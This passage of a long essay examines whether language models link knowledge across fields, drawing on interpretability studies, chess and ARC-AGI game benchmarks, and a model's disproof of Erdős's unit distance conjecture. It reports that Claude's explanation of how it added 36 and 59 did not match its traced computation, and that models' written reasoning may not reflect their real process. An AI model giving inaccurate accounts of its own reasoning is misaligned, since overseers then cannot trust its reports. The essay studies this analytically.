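If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 100 on its French translation and 40 on both, the overlap is 40 of the 160 features active on either, or 25%. The measured overlap was highest in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The difference between the models was especially large for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

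This result is surprising if the storage argument is right, because a larger network would have less need to share. Larger networks may be better at finding what two languages have in common. But the comparison covers only two models, which may also differ in their training.

Languages are also an unusually favourable case for finding shared features. A translation has the same meaning as the original, so almost everything a network learns about the world is useful in both languages. Chemistry and contract law have much less in common. Anthropic suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. That would be transfer, but measuring the overlap in features does not test it directly.

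### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a better test, because many fields use it. Lindsey and colleagues mapped Claude's addition features by giving it all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found two calculations running side by side:

1. One set of features represents the approximate size of the numbers, and another represents their last digits.
2. The approximate calculation adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
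3. The exact calculation uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It works like an entry in a memorised addition table and indicates that the sum ends in 5.
4. Later features combine the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is the textbook method, but the tracing showed no sign that Claude had used it. A model's explanation of how it connected two ideas may be equally unreliable, so researchers who ask whether it used one field to solve a problem in another cannot rely on its answer.

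### The same feature in a list of references

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and Claude had to predict the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Features related to the journal's founding date supplied one part of the sum, and the volume number the other.

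Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9. As expected, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude was predicting the minute when a measurement would end in a table of astronomical observations. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicted minute 45.

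This is some of the best evidence for combination as defined earlier, because Claude used knowledge about a journal together with general arithmetic. The researchers could not explain how it detected that the citation required addition, which is arguably the harder part.

Arithmetic is also where the storage argument most strongly predicts sharing, so the result says little about rarer links.

### One edit that changes several answers

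In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* described a different way to look for shared concepts in newer Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers looked for the direction that prepares the model to say that word, either immediately or later. They calculated, for each layer,

J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

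The derivative measures how much a tiny change in this layer would alter the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts largely cancels out effects specific to one prompt. The researchers could then swap the directions for two words without changing the rest of the activity.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed one answer at most.

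The edit was less reliable across a wider set of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. It produced the intended answer in 76 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers through other mechanisms, or represent them in a form the method doesn't detect.

The method also showed that the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active when the model worked out the opposite of "small" in Chinese. Replacing them with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

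Some tasks did not use these shared directions. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. When asked to continue the passage, however, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model seems to have one mechanism for answering questions about Spanish and another for writing it. Anthropic estimates that the shared directions account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

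So the same network has both shared and separate mechanisms. The shared ones seem to matter most when a task requires combining facts. Anthropic found that they already exist after pretraining, which supports the idea that text prediction can produce them. A shared concept of France lets a model combine facts about geography and money, but it doesn't imply that learning geography made the model better at economics.

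### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found less orderly arithmetic mechanisms in four openly available models, including two versions of Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

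Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. For example, one was active in subtraction problems with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. When the answer was 158, many such neurons each added a little to its score, giving it the highest total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models had neither memorised every answer nor learned a general procedure.

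Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division) were unique to it. Since even these related operations share only some of their neurons, more distant subjects may not share most of theirs.

Claude's method for 36 + 59 is also a patchwork of rules, so the two findings are compatible. The feature for 6 and 9 is as narrow as any rule in Llama, yet Claude used it for journals and astronomy as well as for ordinary sums. A mechanism can therefore be used in many fields without being a general procedure. However, a patchwork may fail on numbers or problems that none of its rules cover.

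### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Earlier research had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict when it would hallucinate (confidently state something false). Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the same neurons predict hallucinations in different domains (*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, April 2026). They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and six sets of questions, and trained a separate detector for each set.

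The score they used is the probability that a detector gives a higher warning to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. Detectors averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. Results for four of the six domains were:

| Detector trained on | General knowledge | Law | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.604 | 0.510 |
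| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.698 | 0.517 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.802 | 0.523 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.585 |

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science rely on similar logical reasoning, which would explain the partial transfer between them. They interpret the generally poor transfer as evidence that models hallucinate through different mechanisms in different domains.

A simpler explanation may be that the question sets differed in the kind of task as well as the subject. The general-knowledge set required recalling facts, the financial set required classifying statements as positive or negative, and the code set required judging whether a program had a security flaw. A wrong answer to a financial question is a misclassification, hardly a hallucination in the usual sense. A detector might also learn that a model is often wrong when it answers "yes" in one set, then fail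 in another where "yes" is usually right. This could explain why some detectors did much worse than chance, including one trained on code that scored 0.210 on moral questions.

The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained the same detector from a different random start, only 47% of the neurons chosen in either run were chosen in both, so two detectors can use different neurons even within one domain. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, so they were signs of an error and not an important cause of it. The study is a good reason to test a detector in every domain where it will be used. It is much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms for each domain than an edit that changes answers in one domain but not in another.

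### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained others to draw the same pictures by the usual method of making small changes to the weights.

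The networks produced matching outputs but represented them differently internally. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes in the conventionally trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a skull. Kumar and colleagues describe the conventional network's representation as fractured, because it splits up what should be one concept, and entangled, because it mixes concepts that should be separate. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalising and at learning new things.

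The experiment shows that a correct output does not guarantee a sensible internal structure. But training on one picture does little to make a network represent mouths and eyes separately, much as training on Go did little to make AlphaGo's knowledge usable for chess. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that mentions mouths and eyes in millions of different contexts. The edits to Claude's concepts of France and "opposite" also show that at least some of its representations are neither fractured nor badly entangled.

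### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Game-playing networks can also contain organised concepts. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at different stages of training. Many of these concepts, including material balance and king safety, could be predicted from the network's activity, although it had learned only from self-play. The network also contained ideas that grandmasters could learn from. Othello-GPT similarly kept track of the board.

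All of these concepts are about a single game. King safety is abstract enough to apply to a huge number of positions that look different, but it has no use outside the game. A network can therefore have rich internal structure without connecting any domains. Likewise, finding a recognisable concept in a language model doesn't show that the model connects domains unless researchers also show that it uses the concept for tasks in different fields.

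### What inspection leaves out

Even when text from two fields activates the same part of a network, the connection may be trivial. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that connects the Bible with computing only through a shared name. It helps the model produce "John" both as the author of the fourth Gospel and in the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

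Researchers also disagree about how often neurons have unrelated jobs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". If this is right, researchers may be able to study sharing in the original neurons, without training a second network to imitate them. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job.

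Methods for inspecting networks can also produce false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found brain activity related to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, methods for finding features and even some causal tests have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running the same method on a random network, as the Othello-GPT researchers did, helps to catch such errors. The changes from Austin to Sacramento and from 1995 to 1998 are harder to dismiss, because the researchers predicted specific new answers and got them.

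The published examples are also a biased sample, because Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the cases that worked. Their method also treats attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, as fixed. It therefore could not show an important step in finding the opposite of "small", which took place in attention. In 2025, analysing a prompt of only a few dozen words took several hours of human work. The researchers mostly looked for shared mechanisms where they had reason to expect them, such as between translations or in sums. None of these studies took a random sample of distant fields and measured how many mechanisms those fields shared.

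A complete inventory of a model's mechanisms would answer that question, but the leading groups no longer make it their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explained a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update*. A complete account had proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring reasoning that a model has not written down.

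## Benchmarks in which language models play games

Researchers can use games to compare language models with AlphaGo's successors without examining the internal workings of either. A language model can play the games that specialist systems were trained on, as well as attempt games that no specialist system has been trained to play. So far, language models have done far better on unfamiliar games than their chess results would suggest.

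### Chess between general models

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning contests, launched Game Arena, which ranks general AI models by their results in games against one another. The first game was chess. According to the organisers' statement on the chess news site Chessdom, the models played using only text, without tools or a program to check that their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won a knockout exhibition between eight models, but the rankings came from a much larger set of games. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised more than a hundred games between every pair of models, but the organisers later put the number at over 40.

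Language models played poorly in Kaggle's Game Arena. The blog post *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025) lists ratings of 1,109 for o4-mini and 667 for Claude Opus 4 on the arena's own scale. An announcement of the launch, quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, said that models played "not very well atm".

By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in chess and in Werewolf, a newly added game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy through conversation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) contrasts these models with Stockfish, which examines millions of positions per second, and likens their reliance on patterns and "intuition" to human play. It bases this on the models' written reasoning, which mentions ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This evidence is weak because a model's description of its reasoning may not match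 its computation, as happened when Claude described how it added 36 and 59.

A more recent table, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, estimates how language models would rate on the chess website Lichess. Its entries include:

| Model | Estimated rating | Likely range | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2003 | 1638–2367 | 5 | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
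| Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | 99.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |

A chess rating near 2000 is that of a good amateur. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked eleventh, is barely ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, a model ten months older. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1755 against programs on Lichess, though the two ratings are not strictly comparable.

Even a model that makes a high percentage of legal moves can have a substantial chance of making an illegal one during a chess game. If 99.5% of its moves are legal and errors are independent, its chance of playing 40 moves without an illegal one is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. At 98.2%, the chance is about 48%. People who know the rules seldom try illegal moves, such as moving a bishop through a pawn, even though they often make bad ones.

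Stockfish is in a different class. Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE* notes that its rating has passed 3700. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent can expect an average score per game of

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A gap of 1,700 points gives an expected score of about one point in 18,000 games. The calculation is rough because the two ratings come from different groups of players, but even a gap of 1,200 would mean about one point in 1,000 games.

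Go offers less to compare. In February 2026, Game Arena covered chess, Werewolf and poker but not Go.

The ban on tools matters because a model that can run programs could get each move from Stockfish, and its rating would then measure Stockfish's skill. Specialised training also complicates the comparison. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, and it then played chess nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. A general model's rating may therefore depend as much on the amount of chess in its training as on any general ability to reason.

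### Grid puzzles

Chess is an awkward test of generality because the training text is full of it. The ARC-AGI series, which began with Chollet's ARC puzzles, tries to avoid this problem by giving every task its own rule. In versions 1 and 2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. In this invented example, numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

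```
First example        Second example       Test

2 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     0 0 0      6 0 1     ? ? ?
0 0 5  →  0 0 0      0 0 0  →  0 4 0      0 0 1  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 5      0 7 0     0 7 0      0 8 0     ? ? ?
```

The first example fits at least two rules. Every coloured cell might move to the bottom row, or every coloured cell might fall until something stops it. In the second example, the 4 stops on top of the 7, which rules out the first rule. So in the test, the 6 falls to the bottom, the 8 stays where it is, and the two 1s move down together. The answer has 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 0 1 in the middle and 6 8 1 at the bottom. Real puzzles usually have larger grids and less obvious rules.

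Language models now come close to the maximum score on both versions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, reports in *Results* that Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2 in June 2026, and that GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% and 95.8% in November. ARC Prize also holds a contest for systems that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on version 2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

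Systems with no general knowledge can also solve some of these puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public puzzles in version 1 and 7% of those in version 2. Faisal mentions another network, with 76 million weights and also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2. Case and Danger's program, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, searches for short rules that fit the examples and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

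None of these systems could discuss a contract or play chess, and the best language models score much higher. Chollet intended the puzzles to measure general ability, but a narrow system can still reach a moderate score by training on them, so such a score does not require breadth, let alone connections between fields.

Skill at the puzzles in version 2 did not always carry over to the games in version 3. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 in July but 7.8% on version 3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on version 2 and 2.6% on version 3. Version 3 also requires a system to keep track of what it has learned over many moves, so these low scores may come from poor memory as well as poor reasoning.

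### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules. At each step, the player receives a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player gets no list of objects, no rules and no statement of the goal.

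One game, called s5i5, has coloured mechanisms that change length or rotate when the player presses the right control. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes extracts from the notes that Astra wrote while playing it. A player could work through a level like this:

1. Press a point on the screen and compare the grid before and after. Suppose that pressing (39,4) makes the colour-9 mechanism shorter.
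2. Record the rule. Astra's notes contain the entry "9−=(39,4)".
3. Find the other controls in the same way. Astra recorded a control for rotation as "rotate=(49,18)".
4. Guess the goal, and revise the guess if reaching it does not complete the level.
5. Plan a series of changes. One of Astra's plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which involves the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10.
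6. Carry out the plan, and correct the rules if the grid changes in an unexpected way.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for puzzle skill. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than that level's median. The human baseline is 100% by definition, though most individuals would score less, because half of those who complete a level need more actions than the median.

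The best model at launch was Claude Opus 4.6, with a score of 0.50%, as R&D World reports. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The results on games that ARC Prize has not released to the public were:

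| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | — |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. AlphaZero learned chess from millions of practice games. Astra also had extensive earlier training, but not on the games in the test.

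The measure counts actions but not computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the whole set of games. ARC Prize paid its human participants $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. At that rate, $18,817 would pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts, before bonuses.

### How much the harness contributes

The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. The article also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol did not have the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported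 that similar changes took Sol from solving at most one level of the game cd82 to solving all six.

A score with the adapter still seems a fair measure of what a model can do. The adapter contains no information about the games, and people also remember what they were thinking one move ago. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because it gives every model the same kind of memory.

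Other harnesses supply more of the method. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it, with no change to its weights. The comparison favours Schema somewhat, because the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%; the 100% was on the public games.

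People can study the public games before they design a harness, so these scores may partly reflect the designers' understanding of the games. ARC Prize demonstrated this with an extreme case, its "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored 95.3% because people had built as much of their own intelligence into it as they could. The same table, copied in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, gives 5.2% for OpenClaw, a more general harness with memory and tools for running code.

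Language models can also score well on unfamiliar games with modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, fitted an open Qwen model with 176 billion weights onto a single graphics card for the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The system tries short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours without training its weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices rather than any single component.

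In a further test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols' movements. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Each program did a narrow job and may be of no use outside tu93, but deciding which programs to write required a more general skill. The results with code are not directly comparable with the human baseline, because the people in ARC Prize's tests had no programming tools or even scratch paper.

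### Whether weak chess shows that models cannot plan

Critics can make a strong argument from chess. The rules are simple, and the training text contains an enormous amount about the game. If a language model trained on all this still plays like a good amateur and occasionally makes illegal moves, it may be imitating familiar play without planning ahead.

The results on unfamiliar games make the general form of this argument hard to maintain. Each game has its own rules, so a player cannot complete it efficiently by copying familiar sequences of moves. The player has to discover how the controls work, choose a goal and plan towards it. GPT-6 Astra usually completed the games in fewer actions than people needed, so it can plan in at least some settings.

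An ARC game shows the player a new grid after every real action, whereas a chess player has to imagine a long series of future positions, including the opponent's replies, and track every piece correctly throughout. Stockfish does this exactly, while a language model without tools has to do it in its activations or in writing. The difference between the games could explain why a model plans well in one and badly in the other, although none of the benchmarks isolates the cause. The criticism therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that planning skill does not carry over evenly from one kind of game to another, even within a single model.

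Defenders of language models can reply that breadth and depth are separate measures, as in the table by Morris and colleagues. Losing to Stockfish shows a lack of depth in chess, but human grandmasters would lose to it too, and nobody concludes that they cannot plan. This is a good defence of the claim that language models are general, but not of the claim that they connect patterns across domains.

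The unfamiliar games are better evidence that language models connect patterns across domains. The board-game networks that Soemers and colleagues tested rarely played a different game well without further training, but GPT-6 Astra could finish a game it had no instructions for without any change to its weights. The skills it used must have come from earlier training on something else, so this is zero-shot transfer on a scale that AlphaGo-type systems have not approached.

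It is less clear what that earlier training was. Scores rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months, while some of the games were public. Developers could have used the public games, or similar ones of their own, for reinforcement learning. The transfer would then have been mostly from one small grid game to another, rather than from less similar training such as programming or mathematics. The benchmark's results fit either explanation, and comparing a base model with a finished one on the same games would help to distinguish them.

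ARC Prize also accepts that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, are much simpler than the real world, and it does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. It plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

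## Case reports of discoveries that linked distant fields

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models had "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge memorized" but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel said that a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom, and might find a cure. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeated the question and reported that Patel had received no good answers.

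One of Patel's examples of a human linking distant fields is the information scientist Don Swanson, who in the 1980s compared medical papers on migraine with papers on magnesium. The two groups of papers hardly referred to each other. A lack of magnesium has effects that resemble those behind a migraine, so Swanson suggested that magnesium might help.

### Answers from 2025

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in science, which some people disputed. Another AI researcher, Abram Demski, started an online discussion in response. He had heard secondhand about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a change that fixed it, and the chemist could not find the idea online. A better-documented example is FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which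 a language model wrote millions of short programs. A few of them built a record set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The result was new, but it came from trying many programs on one problem and did not need a link to another field.

Others accepted the premise and tried to explain it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, from April 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people don't see everything that follows from what they know either. English speakers use "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps" all their lives without noticing that the words share an old root meaning luck. Someone has to think of two of the words together, and there are too many pairs to try them all. Among N facts the number of pairs is

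N(N − 1) / 2

so a million facts make about 500 billion pairs.

Patel replied that some people find such links anyway. The anthropologist David Anthony noticed that languages in Europe and India share words for "wheel" and "cart", which are inventions of the last 6,000 years. He concluded that one group had passed its language on to both regions, and genetic evidence supported the idea about a decade later. Another critic suggested that well-read people had already found the easy connections. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel countered that the number of possible pairs of facts roughly quadruples when knowledge doubles, so people are unlikely to have checked them all.

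Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who took part in the same April conversation, offered the explanation that pretraining does not strongly reward connections of this kind and that nobody had seriously trained a model to make them. The loss formula supports his first point, since a link that no document mentions cannot help to predict any document.

The essayist Gwern Branwen blamed the way people use the models. In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern points out that a model's weights stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing from its own work, and that it computes only when somebody gives it a task. People seem to go on combining ideas in the background, which may be why a solution sometimes occurs to them in the shower. Gwern proposed an artificial substitute:

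1. A program picks two stored facts or ideas at random.
2. A language model looks for a link between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program stores the best results, which can then form pairs with everything else.

Nearly all the pairs would be worthless, and Gwern guesses that the process might cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use. The third step is also a weak point, because the two language models that judged proposed connections in the *Discovery by Dreaming* experiment often disagreed about which were novel.

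### Erdős's grid

A year later, a model made a connection that Patel accepts as the kind he had asked for. It concerned a question the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Among n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n. Erdős found a better way to use the grid, which is to ignore its spacing and choose a longer distance that occurs more often. Put the points at whole-number coordinates and draw a circle around one of them. If the squared radius is 5, the circle passes through every point (a, b), measured from the centre, for which a² + b² = 5. These are (1, 2) and the seven others that come from swapping the numbers or changing their signs. Larger circles can pass through more:

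| Squared radius | Prime factors | Solutions, apart from order and sign | Grid points on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | (1, 2) | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | (1, 8), (4, 7) | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | (4, 33), (9, 32), (12, 31), (23, 24) | 32 |

Shrinking the picture until the radius is 1 turns all of these into unit distances. In a grid much larger than the circle, nearly every point then has 8, 16 or 32 partners. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 4n, 8n or 16n pairs.

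The doubling comes from the prime factors. Mathematicians can treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind, with a and b whole, are called Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes break into two factors among them:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

To get a point on the circle for 65, choose one factor from each line and multiply. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which is the point (4, 7), and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which is the point (8, −1). There are four ways to choose, and multiplying each result by 1, −1, i or −i gives 16 points. One more prime would double the number of points again.

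Only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 add points in this way, and they get larger: 5, 13, 17, 29, 37. Going from 32 partners to 64 multiplies the squared radius by 29, and going on to 128 multiplies it by another 37. The grid has to grow at the same rate to contain the circle, so each doubling costs more points than the last. Erdős showed that the number of pairs grows like

n^(1 + c / log log n)

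for some constant c. The addition to the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better, so that the addition must always shrink to zero, and offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

### Fixed primes and a growing number system

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians then checked, simplified and discussed the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and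 colleagues).

Erdős kept one number system, the Gaussian integers, and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. A number field is a system that extends the ordinary fractions with extra numbers such as i or √2, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to describe one of its members. A prime can break into more factors in a larger field. The Gaussian integers give 17 one pair of factors, 4 + i and 4 − i. If √2 is also available, then

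17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2)

and each of these factors breaks into a pair of its own. One prime now offers two choices, which can be made in four ways instead of two. In a suitable field that offers d such choices, the number of ways is 2^d.

In outline, the construction works like this:

1. Fix a set of ordinary primes.
2. Build an endless sequence of number fields, each containing the one before, in which these primes keep breaking into as many factors as possible.
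3. In each field, choose one factor from every pair, in all possible ways.
4. Sort the choices into classes. In many fields, a combination of factors does not correspond to any actual number, but dividing one combination by another from the same class does give one. If there are 1,000 combinations and 10 classes, at least one class must hold 100 of them.
5. Use the numbers from step 4 to make many numbers of size exactly 1. In the plane, each of these is a step of unit length in a different direction.
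6. Plot numbers from the field as points. Every number has several conjugates, which replace √2 with −√2 and so on, and the construction keeps only numbers whose conjugates all stay inside a fixed window. This leaves finitely many points, and a large share of the unit steps lead from one plotted point to another.

Both the number of points and the number of partners per point now grow by roughly constant factors as the degree rises. Suppose, to invent some figures, that each increase in d multiplies the points by 1,000 and the partners by 1.1. After d increases there are n = 1,000^d points, each with about 1.1^d partners, and

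1.1^d = n^(ln 1.1 / ln 1,000) ≈ n^0.014

The exponent 0.014 doesn't shrink as n grows, whereas Erdős's addition does, so the new arrangement eventually wins.

All of this depends on the second step. As number fields grow, their members usually spread further apart and the number of classes increases, and either effect could cancel the gain. Class field towers, which Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 can be infinite, limit both effects. In 2021, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna published a way to make chosen primes split completely at every level of such a tower. Algebraic number theorists knew these tools, but people studying distances between points generally did not use them.

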